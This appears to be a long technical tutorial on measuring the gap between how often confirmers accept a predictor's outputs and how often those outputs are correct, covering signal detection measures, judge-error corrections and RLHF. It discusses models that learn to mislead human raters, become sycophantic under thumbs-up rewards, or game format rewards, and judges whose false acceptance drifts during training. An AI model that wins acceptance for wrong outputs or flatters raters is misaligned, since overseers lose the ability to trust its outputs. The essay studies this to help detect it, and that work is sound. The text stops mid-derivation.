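# Measuring the gap between how often people accept a predictor's outputs and how often those outputs are correct

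## Confirmers, outcomes and what training rewards

The acceptance gap is the difference between how often people accept a predictor's outputs and how often those outputs are correct. Developers have a particular reason to measure it when they train the predictor on people's decisions to accept or reject its outputs, using each decision as a label. This training makes the predictor more accurate if people mostly accept correct outputs. But if people also accept wrong outputs that come with good explanations, training can raise acceptance without improving accuracy.

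A model might examine photographs of skin lesions, classify each lesion as malignant or benign, and give a short reason, such as an irregular border. A clinician reads both the classification and the reason, then accepts or rejects the classification. Later, a pathologist examines tissue from a biopsy of the lesion and determines whether it was malignant.

The model here is the predictor, and its output is the call and the reason. The clinician is the confirmer, the person (or, in some set-ups, another model) who sees an output and accepts or rejects it. The biopsy result is the independently resolved outcome, which is the truth about the item, established without using the confirmer's judgment or the predictor's output. If the clinician accepts 90 of 100 calls and 75 of the 100 are correct according to biopsy, the acceptance rate is 90%, the accuracy is 75% and the gap is 15 percentage points.

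Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, followed 1,230 lesions through a National Health Service dermatology department in the north-west of England, where an algorithm called DERM suggests a diagnosis before the patient sees a dermatologist. For 318 of the lesions, they could compare both DERM's and the dermatologist's diagnoses with a biopsy. DERM got the exact diagnosis right in 28.6% of these, and the dermatologists in 61.6%. DERM was better at detecting cancer, catching 95.3% of the cancers among biopsied lesions against the dermatologists' 88.5%, but it also raised far more false alarms. Anyone computing accuracy therefore has to decide first whether a correct call means the exact diagnosis or just "cancer".

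A high acceptance rate is not a fault if the predictor's outputs are usually correct. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, which also recorded acceptances, clinicians diagnosed an image, saw the AI's recommendation and then gave a final diagnosis. The AI's recommendation differed from their first diagnosis in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the recommendation in 395 of those, and 379 of the resulting diagnoses were correct. They rejected it in the other 104, and only 33 of those final diagnoses were correct.

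### Which of them becomes the label

In many pipelines, the confirmer's verdict is used for training. Pre-filled labels are the clearest example. The model fills in "benign", and an annotator reviews it and corrects it if it seems wrong. The final entry becomes the label, so an annotator who does nothing accepts the model's answer.

Thumbs-up ratings work the same way, with users as the confirmers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was noticeably more flattering and more likely to validate users' doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company blamed several changes acting together and thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

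Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes a code editor's autocomplete model whose training rewards suggestions that programmers accept and penalises those they don't. Whether the code is correct affects this reward only through the programmer's decision to press Tab. The company behind the editor later trained a coding agent on users' responses too. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues defend the practice in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, arguing that people with real work to do are harder to fool than a benchmark, and that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. This defence depends mostly on that condition, because programmers want working code but the editor can record only what they do when they see it.

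Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts a second model between the confirmer and the predictor. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe in three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They then show people alternative answers from it, record which ones they prefer, and train a reward model to imitate those preferences. The reward model gives any answer a single score. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them in place of people, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

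Lambert points out that the preferred answer in such data is often not correct. It only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. In some cases, such as mathematics, developers can automatically pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, so the preferred answer is the correct one. RLHF is also now only one stage of training. Developers commonly add reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer, so one model may have learned from both preferences and checked answers.

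Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three quantities in RLHF: whether an output is correct, whether a person under time pressure rates it correct, and what score the training reward gives it. A predictor can raise the training score with outputs that people would immediately reject. They cite a summarisation model whose barely readable summaries scored highly on an automatic measure. A predictor can also raise the score with wrong outputs that people accept. They consider this worse, because people can at least refuse an output they recognise as bad. Accepted errors also widen the gap between human acceptance and accuracy. A rising reward-model score could come from either kind of output, so the measurement has to include human verdicts.

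### Paying for acceptance, paying for outcomes

Training can reward a predictor when a confirmer accepts its output (an acceptance-based reward) or when the resolved outcome shows that the output was correct (an outcome-based reward). If the lesion model calls a melanoma benign and the clinician accepts the call, the model receives the full acceptance-based reward and no outcome-based reward. If the clinician rejects a correct call, the model receives the full outcome-based reward and no acceptance-based reward.

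The simplest outcome-based reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Its objective is accuracy, but *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) warns that a model trained this way will tend towards overconfidence. The stated confidence earns nothing, so the reward does nothing to keep it honest. Forecasting researchers often use the Brier score instead. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trains a 14-billion-parameter language model to give the probability of a future event, with the reward

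R = −(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Applied to lesions, a stated 0.9 for "malignant" earns −0.01 if the biopsy finds cancer and −0.81 if it doesn't. If the true chance of cancer is q, the expected reward is −q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p². The derivative with respect to p is 2(q − p), so the expected reward peaks where p equals q. The model does best by reporting the real chance, and no clinician's opinion appears anywhere in the formula.

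Developers still have reasons to use acceptances as a reward. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) notes that outcome rewards in forecasting are sparse and delayed. In *FutureWorld* (2026), a training environment built on live questions about the world, the reward comes only when each question resolves. By contrast, Jain reports that Cursor can send out a new checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and collect users' verdicts on it in an hour and a half to two hours. A biopsy takes longer than that, and most harmless moles are never biopsied. Xu et al. also caution that a reward based on a single realised outcome can encourage reasoning that merely rationalises what happened.

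The gap between a person's verdict and the outcome also depends on when the person gives the verdict. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, study advice such as a shopping assistant's. A shopper buying a television who rates the assistant at the end of the chat has to predict whether the television will suit them, and the assistant's own claims influence that prediction. A rating given after the television arrives is still a human verdict, but the shopper has much less to predict because the purchase has already tested some of the assistant's claims.

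### What makes an outcome independent

The biopsy in the lesion example counts as independent if the pathologist who reads it has not seen the model's call and the clinician who accepted the call takes no part in the reading. *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Differentiating Ocular Surface Squamous Neoplasia* (2026), a study of growths on the surface of the eye, comes close to this ideal. It took its diagnoses from the original pathology reports, which did not depend on the AI's predictions. Three specialists also gave a consensus opinion before they saw the pathology results, and the study treated agreement with pathology and agreement with the specialists as separate results.

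Now suppose the hospital has no biopsies and instead uses the diagnosis in the patient's chart, written by the same clinician who accepted or rejected the model's call. If the clinician accepts a call of "benign", the chart records benign and the call counts as correct. If the clinician rejects it, the chart records malignant and the call counts as wrong. Measured accuracy then equals the acceptance rate, and the gap is zero however many melanomas the model has missed. More data won't help, because the clinician's decision also determines the recorded diagnosis in every new case.

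A pathologist who sees the model's call before reading the slide falls between these two cases, because the reading is fresh but takes judgment, which the call can influence. *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* explains that when the reference standard (medicine's term for whatever is used to determine the correct answer) needs subjective interpretation, knowing the test result may guide that interpretation and make the test look more accurate than it is. STARD, a checklist for diagnostic studies available from the EQUATOR Network, therefore asks authors to report whether the people assessing the reference standard had the test's results. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)* asks whether they had the AI model's output.

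An outcome that the model didn't influence can still be a poor test of whether the model was correct. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) examined 44 studies of AI systems that find inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, the reference label was a human reading of the same image the model saw, or its source couldn't be established. Such readers may never have seen the model's output, but they can't report lesions that the image doesn't show. In a series of human cadavers, a single digital X-ray view revealed 27% of the lesions confirmed by tissue examination, and a three-dimensional scan revealed 89%. One commercial platform found 92.3% of lesions when judged against human readings of the same images, and 47.9% when judged against blinded readings of three-dimensional scans. Those two figures come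 from separate evaluations, so the reference standard may not explain the whole difference.

Biopsies pose a different problem because doctors order them for lesions that look suspicious. In the English study, 274 of the 1,230 lesions led to a discharge before any in-person assessment. An accuracy figure from biopsied lesions alone leaves out most of the "benign" calls that clinicians accepted, which could include some of the most harmful mistakes. *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*, a systematic review, included studies that used clinical follow-up or expert consensus for unremoved benign lesions. Follow-up can check the model's call if someone re-examines the patient, but expert consensus can do so only if the experts have not seen that call.

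Earnshaw and colleagues recommend training the algorithm on the biopsy result rather than the clinician's diagnosis, because the dermatologists themselves often missed the exact diagnosis.

### When acceptance outruns accuracy

Suppose that over a year of training on clinicians' verdicts, acceptance of the lesion model's calls rises from 80% to 90%, while its accuracy, measured by biopsy, stays at 75%. Training may have rewarded acceptance, so that the model now gives reasons that persuade clinicians, or the rise may have another cause.

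The first answer seems plausible. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a version without a confirmer. The reward has one part for putting an answer in the required format and another for getting it right. When the problems are too hard for the model, the format reward climbs to its maximum while accuracy stays near zero, because the model can learn the format but not how to solve the problems. Similarly, it is easier to write a confident sentence about a lesion's border than to tell whether the lesion is an early melanoma or a mole.

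But the same figures could arise in other ways:

- **Lenient confirmers.** The clinicians may have become readier to accept whatever they see, from workload or habit, or the hospital may have changed who does the confirming.
- **Harder items.** The mix of lesions may have become more difficult, which holds accuracy down even if the model has improved, while clinicians go on accepting because the difficulty is invisible to them as well.
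- **A faulty reference standard.** The biopsy readings, or whatever stands in for them, may be wrong often enough to mark correct calls as errors.

All of these are plausible. In the middle-ear study, senior residents accepted 84.0% of the recommendations that contradicted their first diagnosis and professors accepted 65.8%, so a change in who is on duty could shift the acceptance rate even if the model stayed the same. Alkhattab and Bokhary cite a dental system that found 33.6% of lesions smaller than a millimetre and at least 80% of those between one and five millimetres, so a run of small lesions would lower its accuracy. Their comparison of X-rays with tissue shows how much disease a weak reference can miss, and a model that correctly flagged such disease would score lower for it.

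Several causes can contribute to the gap between acceptance and correctness, so an audit has to hold the other causes fixed before it can attribute any of the gap to persuasion. Even then, the training may not be responsible, because a model can write convincing reasons for wrong calls before it has received any verdicts from clinicians. An increase in this effect from one checkpoint to the next is evidence that the training contributes to it.

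## Measuring acceptance against accuracy

In the lesion example, the clinician accepted 90 of the model's 100 calls, and 75 of the 100 were correct. These totals don't show which calls the clinician accepted. The 90 could include all 75 correct calls and 15 of the 25 wrong ones, or all 25 wrong calls and only 65 of the correct ones. The same 15-point gap could therefore come from a clinician who accepts 60% of the model's mistakes or from one who accepts all of them.

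An auditor can tell these clinicians apart by sorting the outputs by verdict and by resolved outcome. Three rates then describe the result: accuracy (c), the true acceptance rate (T) and the false acceptance rate (F). T is the share of correct outputs that confirmers accept, and F is the share of wrong outputs that they accept. Each cell of this table is a share of all outputs:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
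|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | cT | (1 − c)F | acceptance |
| Rejected | c(1 − T) | (1 − c)(1 − F) | 1 − acceptance |
| Total | c | 1 − c | 1 |

The top row adds up to the acceptance rate:

acceptance = cT + (1 − c)F

Subtracting c gives the gap:

gap = (1 − c)F − c(1 − T)

The gap is the share of outputs that confirmers wrongly accept minus the share they wrongly reject. For the clinician who accepts every correct call, the gap is 15 − 0 = 15 percentage points, and for the one who accepts every wrong call, it is 25 − 10 = 15 percentage points.

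Much of the recent work on this arithmetic concerns language models that judge other models' answers. Researchers in this area usually call T the sensitivity and 1 − F the specificity.

### Why the gap can be zero

Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out in the gap. Suppose the lesion model is right half the time and the clinician accepts or rejects each call by coin toss. Then c, T and F are all 50%, and each of the four cells holds 25 calls out of 100. Acceptance and accuracy are both 50%, so the gap is zero, even though the verdicts contain no information about which calls are correct. A perfect confirmer, who accepts every correct call and rejects every wrong one, would also produce a gap of zero. An auditor should therefore always report T and F with the gap.

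*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tests a language-model judge that checks recommended items against a catalogue. The judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which partly cancelled out, so the measured rate shifted by only 4 points. That is accurate enough for estimating the overall rate, but it doesn't show whether any single verdict is right.

The gap can also change while confirmers behave exactly as before. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge with a T of 90% and an F of 30%. Its acceptance rate overstates accuracy when accuracy is below 75% and understates it above that point, which in general is F/(F + 1 − T). If a model improves from 60% to 90% accuracy under this judge, acceptance rises from 66% to 84%, and the gap goes from +6 points to −6. The gap changes because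 there are fewer wrong outputs to accept and more correct ones to reject.

### Splitting a rise in acceptance

The question from the lesion example was why acceptance rises over training when accuracy barely moves. In an illustrative case with 1,000 outputs from each of two checkpoints, accuracy rises from 50% to 52%, T from 75% to 85% and F from 40% to 60%.

| Outputs per 1,000 | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
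|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 375 | 442 |
| Correct and rejected | 125 | 78 |
| Wrong and accepted | 200 | 288 |
| Wrong and rejected | 300 | 192 |

Acceptance rises from 57.5% to 73.0%, and the gap widens from 7.5 to 21 points. To divide the 15.5-point rise in acceptance among the three rates, the auditor can use a simple identity. When two numbers change, the change in their product equals the mean of each number times the change in the other, added together. Applying this to cT and to (1 − c)F gives

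change in acceptance = mean(T − F) × Δc + mean(c) × ΔT + (1 − mean(c)) × ΔF

where Δ means the later value minus the earlier one.

| Part | Calculation | Points of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 × 2 | 0.6 |
| Recognition | 0.51 × 10 | 5.1 |
| False acceptance | 0.49 × 20 | 9.8 |

The accuracy part is small because only 2% more of the outputs are correct, and being correct raises an output's chance of acceptance by 30 percentage points on average. The recognition part is an improvement because confirmers now reject fewer correct outputs. But almost two thirds of the rise in acceptance comes from confirmers accepting a larger share of the wrong outputs. The share of accepted outputs that are correct fell from 65% at the earlier checkpoint to 61% at the later one, so anyone who relies on accepted outputs is worse off.

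The formula uses means by convention. Weighting each change by the earlier checkpoint's values instead would give 0.7, 5.0 and 10.0 points, which add up to 0.2 points more than the total change. Using means distributes that remainder among the terms. The choice makes little difference here, but it would matter more if accuracy had changed a lot along with T and F.

This calculation shows that the higher F added 9.8 points to acceptance, but not what raised F, so the 9.8 points can't yet be called a persuasion effect.

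### Discrimination and leniency

T and F both rose in the example. Confirmers may have become worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones, or more willing to accept any output. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception and decisions, has a separate measure for each change.

In the theory, the confirmer's impression of an output is a point on a scale from "looks wrong" to "looks right". Correct outputs tend to land higher on the scale than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. In the simplest version, the groups form two bell curves of equal width, and the confirmer accepts every output above some threshold. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those centres. A negative criterion means the confirmer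 leans towards accepting.

d′ = z(T) − z(F)

criterion = −½ [z(T) + z(F)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(50%) is 0 and z(75%) is about 0.67. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite z. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measures how well people tell AI teammates from human ones, avoids this problem by adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. If confirmers accepted none of 20 wrong outputs, F would become 0.5/21, or 2.4%.

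Between the earlier and later checkpoints, d′ fell from about 0.93 to 0.78 and the criterion fell from about −0.21 to −0.64. Confirmers became slightly worse at discriminating and much more lenient, and the leniency explains most of the extra false acceptances. The change in criterion alone would have raised F from 40% to 57%, while the change in d′ alone would have raised F to 43% and lowered T to 73%.

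Persuasion could lower either d′ or the criterion. If the model learns to argue for its wrong outputs as well as it argues for its correct ones, wrong outputs look more like correct ones and d′ falls. If it learns to write everything in a more assured tone, all its outputs look better by the same amount. The calculated criterion then falls even if the confirmer's threshold hasn't moved, because the formula locates the threshold relative to the curves. The criterion would also fall if a tired clinician started accepting outputs more readily, so the two rates alone can't show whether persuasion or leniency lowered it.

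Confirmers may also have good reasons to be lenient. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that the best criterion depends on how much is gained or lost from each outcome. If a clinic began requiring clinicians to spend time on every call they rejected, the best criterion would fall. A more accurate predictor also justifies more acceptance, but only slightly more in this example. For a confirmer who minds both kinds of mistake equally, the best criterion is 0 when accuracy is 50%, and about −0.10 when accuracy is 52% and d′ is 0.78. The observed shift of 0.43 is much larger.

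Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply these measures to more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets. In their model, when an AI is more accurate than the people it advises, accepting more of its advice improves the final decisions, even if people aren't very good at telling good advice from bad. In one dataset, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy and the AI with 87%, and the people would have done better just by deferring more often.

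Their rates also need care, because they cover only cases in which the person's initial judgment differed from the AI's. There, people adopted the AI's judgment 34% of the time when it was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. This looks like reluctance, with a criterion of about +0.6. But across the datasets the AI was correct in 77% of cases, and people initially disagreed with correct advice in only 21% of all cases and with wrong advice in 13%. If agreement from the start counts as acceptance, T comes to roughly 82% and F to roughly 55%, and the criterion becomes about −0.5, which looks like leniency. The acceptance figures from the middle-ear study are also limited to disagreements, so an auditor shouldn't compare them with rates for all outputs.

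### Measuring confidence as well as verdicts

Yes-or-no verdicts can miss changes in confidence. If a clinician's confidence in a wrong call rises from 75% to 100%, the verdict is "accept" both times. An auditor can instead ask confirmers how confident they are that each output is correct and average the answers to get a confidence-weighted acceptance rate. The formulas for acceptance, the gap and the three-part split still hold if T is the mean confidence in correct outputs and F is the mean confidence in wrong ones.

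The two versions of F can differ a great deal. Suppose confidence in every wrong output rises from 50% to 75%. If only confidence above 50% counts as acceptance, the thresholded F rises from 0% to 100%, while the confidence-weighted F rises by 25 points.

Wen and colleagues recorded confidence on a five-step scale from 0% to 100% and counted anything above 50% as acceptance, so an unsure evaluator counted as rejecting the output. The study of AI teammates left "not sure" answers out of its signal detection analysis. Both rules are defensible, but they can give different values of F when many confirmers are unsure, so an audit has to use the same rule for every checkpoint.

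Wen and colleagues also warn against treating their evaluators' confidence ratings as real probabilities, because they set the payments to discourage answers of 50%. For computer programs, an evaluator earned $9 for a correct verdict at 100% confidence and $1 for an incorrect one. At 75% confidence the payments were $4 and $2, and an answer of 50% earned $2. An evaluator with no idea whether a program worked would therefore expect $5 from answering 100%, $3 from answering 75% and $2 from the honest answer of 50%, so average confidence partly reflects the payment scheme. Paying confirmers by the Brier score would give them the highest expected payment for reporting their confidence honestly, as it does for predictors.

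### Correcting acceptance for confirmers' mistakes

A hospital might have thousands of acceptances and only a few hundred biopsies. If the auditor knows T and F, the acceptance formula can be solved for accuracy:

c = (acceptance − F) / (T − F)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges. People label a small calibration set, the developers use those labels to estimate the judge's T and F, and the judge then scores a much larger set on its own. At the earlier checkpoint, the correction gives the exact accuracy, (57.5 − 40)/(75 − 40) = 50%.

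*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that T has to be greater than F. For the coin-tossing clinician, T and F are equal, so the denominator is zero and accuracy can't be recovered, however many verdicts there are. When T and F are close, small errors in their estimates cause large errors in the estimated accuracy. In the catalogue study, one of the two error rates for a film dataset was estimated from only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected figures were below zero.

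Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains unbiased when the new outputs differ in accuracy from the calibration set, as long as T and F stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this assumption when it applies error rates from 164 labelled pairs of review comments to 65,704 pairs. The assumption may be reasonable for a fixed collection of comments, but it is much riskier for a predictor in training, since training can change which wrong outputs the confirmer sees and how convincing they are.

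Suppose the auditor in the worked example measures T and F at the earlier checkpoint and reuses them at the later one. The corrected accuracy is then (73 − 40)/(75 − 40), or about 94%, while the true accuracy is 52%. Uncorrected acceptance overstated accuracy by 21 points, so the correction doubles the error. It also makes a model that hardly improved appear to have almost mastered the task.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives a formula for this kind of error. In the notation used here, it is

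error in estimated accuracy = [cΔT + (1 − c)ΔF] / (old T − old F)

where c is the true accuracy at the later checkpoint. The higher F adds 27 points to the estimate and the higher T adds another 15. Better recognition of correct outputs therefore misleads the auditor too, though it is good news in itself. The denominator makes matters worse when confirmers were poor judges to begin with, because a small T − F magnifies any change.

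Fiedler also found the failure in real data. A language-model judge, Mistral Large, read two models' reasoning on biology questions and decided whether it led to the right answer. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but it scored 12.7 points lower on the judge's raw verdicts. Correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers widened that gap to 33 points, and the smallest gap within the 95% interval was 19 points. The judge had accepted almost all of Qwen's correct answers but only about three quarters of Gemma's.

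Fiedler advises measuring T − F separately for each model and checking whether the difference between models is close to zero. This check can flag a problem but can't rule one out. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically level and the difference in T − F was within the range of chance, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind. The PPI++ estimator did better when it had labels for each model. It takes the accuracy in the labelled set and adjusts it for the difference in acceptance between the full set and the labelled set. Checkpoints are in effect separate models, so each needs its own labels.

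### Error rates that move during training

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) apply the correction during training in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*. Their agents carry out tasks on a computer desktop, and a vision-language model judges from the final screenshot whether the task is done. Sumyk and Kosovan estimate this evaluator's error rates on separate tasks, then replace each verdict r (1 for done, 0 for not done) with (r − F)/(T − F). Across three benchmarks, training on the corrected reward gave success rates 5.1 points higher on average than training on the raw verdicts.

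But they warn that the evaluator's error rates may change as the agent improves and reaches different screens, which would bias any correction based on the old estimates. The correction also doesn't remove the incentive to win false acceptances. With a T of 75% and an F of 40%, an accepted output earns about 1.71 and a rejected one about −1.14, so a wrong output still earns more if the evaluator accepts it.

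F can drift quickly during training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on arithmetic using a deliberately faulty checker. The checker's error rates stayed constant throughout training when its mistakes were random, but when it accepted wrong answers that were numerically close to the right one, F rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Measuring F before training would not have revealed that this would happen.

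Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of automatic checkers and found that almost all the published error rates came from fixed sets of outputs. They recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. They also caution that drift is still a hypothesis for ordinary checkers that compare answers with a key, because the evidence comes mainly from experiments outside reinforcement learning.

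*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a way to keep one of the rates up to date with less work. A simple program checks mathematical answers, and a small language model rechecks rejected answers. The rejections it overturns give a running estimate of how often the program rejects correct answers, and so of T. They give no estimate of F, because the model doesn't recheck accepted answers. An auditor looking for persuasion therefore also has to resolve a sample of accepted outputs.

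### When the remaining errors are harder

F can rise even if training has not made the model more persuasive. Suppose half of the lesion model's mistakes are obvious and clinicians accept 20% of them, while the other half are subtle and clinicians accept 60%. F is then 40%. If training eliminates the obvious mistakes, only the subtle ones remain and F rises to 60%, although clinicians still accept subtle mistakes at the same rate as before.

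Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, observed a change of this kind across models of different strength. They gave language-model verifiers solutions from 15 models and recorded how often the verifiers rejected wrong ones. On mathematics, one verifier rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B, so F rose from 32% to 83%. The comparison used problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong answer, so the rise wasn't simply due to the stronger model failing on harder problems. Weaker models' mistakes were easy to catch because these models often contradicted themselves, whereas stronger models tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

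None of these models had trained against that verifier. But they were all instruction-tuned and may have learned different styles of presentation, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the difficulty of the errors. T also rose slightly with the strength of the model. A rise in both T and F can therefore come from a more capable model, though in the worked example it might suggest a more persuasive one.

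T can also move in the other direction. In the same study, as Gupta and Joshi summarise it, the verifiers wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest. If a model starts to solve hard problems, verifiers may reject more of its correct answers.

The change in accuracy limits how much of a rise in F can come from eliminating easy errors. In the worked example, the number of wrong outputs per 1,000 falls from 500 to 480. Even if confirmers would have rejected all 20 of the eliminated errors, they would accept 200 of the remaining 480, and F would be 41.7%. F is actually 60%, so eliminating easy errors can't account for the whole rise. The model could also have replaced some obvious mistakes with the same number of subtle ones, which would raise F without changing accuracy.

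Wen and colleagues reduce this problem by calculating F only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. This keeps the set of questions fixed, but the model's mistakes on them can still differ. Their reading questions had only two options, so a model that was wrong both times had chosen the same wrong option, and only its argument could have changed. But two wrong programs for the same problem can contain different bugs, and the later bug may be harder to find even if the model presents its program no more persuasively.

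## What theory says about rewarding acceptance

If the lesion model receives a reward of 1 for each accepted output, its average reward is the acceptance rate, cT + (1 − c)F. Under the outcome-based reward, its average reward is its accuracy, c. The difference between these averages is the acceptance gap. At a fixed accuracy, the model can therefore increase its acceptance-based reward only by widening the gap.

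The two rewards favour the same outputs if, for each lesion, the output that clinicians are most likely to accept is also the one most likely to be correct. This can hold even if clinicians are poor judges. If they would accept a wrong call of "benign" 60% of the time and a correct call of "malignant" on the same lesion 70% of the time, the correct call still gets the higher average reward. For a faint early melanoma, the order might be reversed. Clinicians might accept "malignant" 55% of the time if it comes with a note that the signs are weak, and "benign" 80% of the time if it comes with a confident sentence about a regular border. The acceptance-based reward then averages 0.80 for the wrong call and 0.55 for the correct one. Even if clinicians rarely make this mistake overall, training on acceptance will favour the wrong call on the lesions where they are more likely to accept it.

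The acceptance formula also shows how much acceptance rises with accuracy and with F. At the earlier checkpoint in the worked example, accuracy was 50%, T was 75% and F was 40%. Raising accuracy by one point would raise acceptance by T − F, or 0.35 points, while raising F by one point would raise it by 1 − c, or 0.5 points. At 90% accuracy, raising F by one point would add only 0.1 points. The incentive to win false acceptances is therefore strongest on tasks the model often gets wrong. Whether training increases false acceptances also depends on which kind of improvement is easier to find.

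### One-off fitting and online training

A developer might collect clinicians' final labels once and fit a model to predict them. If the clinicians consistently labelled early melanomas benign, the model will do the same. But its outputs can't change labels that were collected before it existed, so the fitting doesn't reward it for influencing anyone.

In online reinforcement learning that rewards acceptance, the model produces outputs, clinicians accept or reject them, and training makes the accepted kind more likely. A phrase that leads clinicians to accept wrong predictions therefore raises the reward. Choosing between versions by acceptance rate has a similar effect without any reinforcement learning. A developer who tries ten equally accurate checkpoints and keeps the one with the highest acceptance rate has picked the one that clinicians found most convincing.

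Refitting the model in rounds falls in between. Suppose clinicians accept all 75 of the lesion model's correct calls and 15 of its 25 wrong ones, and correct the 10 they reject. Of the 100 resulting labels, 85 are right. A new model that reproduces these labels is 85% accurate, and clinicians have already accepted every mistake it makes. If they react as they did before, they accept all 100 calls. F rises from 60% to 100%, although the gap stays at 15 points and nobody rewarded the model for persuading. If the developer also trains the new model to imitate the reasons in accepted outputs, it learns the convincing reasons for wrong calls too, and each round selects for influence.

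Training on a fixed dataset doesn't always remove the incentive to influence people. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains agents on recordings of people working together, with no new interaction. An agent can combine pieces of different recordings to find ways of steering a partner that nobody in the data had used, such as putting a plate next to someone to get them to start plating food. An auditor therefore has to check whether the training objective rewards matching labels or, as it did for these agents, useful responses from a person.

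RLHF combines a one-off fit of the reward model with later optimisation of the language model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what this does to sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. In an idealised version of RLHF, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

old probability × exp(β × reward)

where β is the strength of the optimisation. Suppose the original model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer one point above every correcting one. With a β of 1, the trained model agrees 40% of the time, and with a β of 2, 65%. If the correcting answers scored one point higher instead, a β of 1 would reduce agreement to 8%. In general, agreement increases exactly when it correlates positively with exp(β × reward) among the original model's answers. A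 model that almost never agrees to begin with therefore changes much less.

The reward model's preference for agreement comes from the raters, and depends on how strongly they favour one answer in each pairing as well as which kind they usually choose. Under weak optimisation, with a reward model that exactly reproduces the raters' preferences, whether agreement increases or decreases depends on the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer over the correcting one. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairings out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is absurd. The average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward model scores correcting answers higher on average. Strong optimisation can still increase agreement if a few agreeing answers have very high scores.

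Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, the one they kept agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and less often on the others, as the theory predicts.

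They conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because someone with a misconception may prefer the answer that repeats it. Thumbs-up ratings from users have this problem.

### A rational judge can be persuaded

In the examples so far, confirmers make mistakes or have biases. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a gap can arise even when the confirmer reasons perfectly.

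In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict every defendant. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call. The judge knows what he chose, and he must report the result truthfully.

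Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30%. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and some innocent ones. If it incriminates an innocent defendant with probability q, then by Bayes's rule the probability of guilt after an incriminating result is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q)

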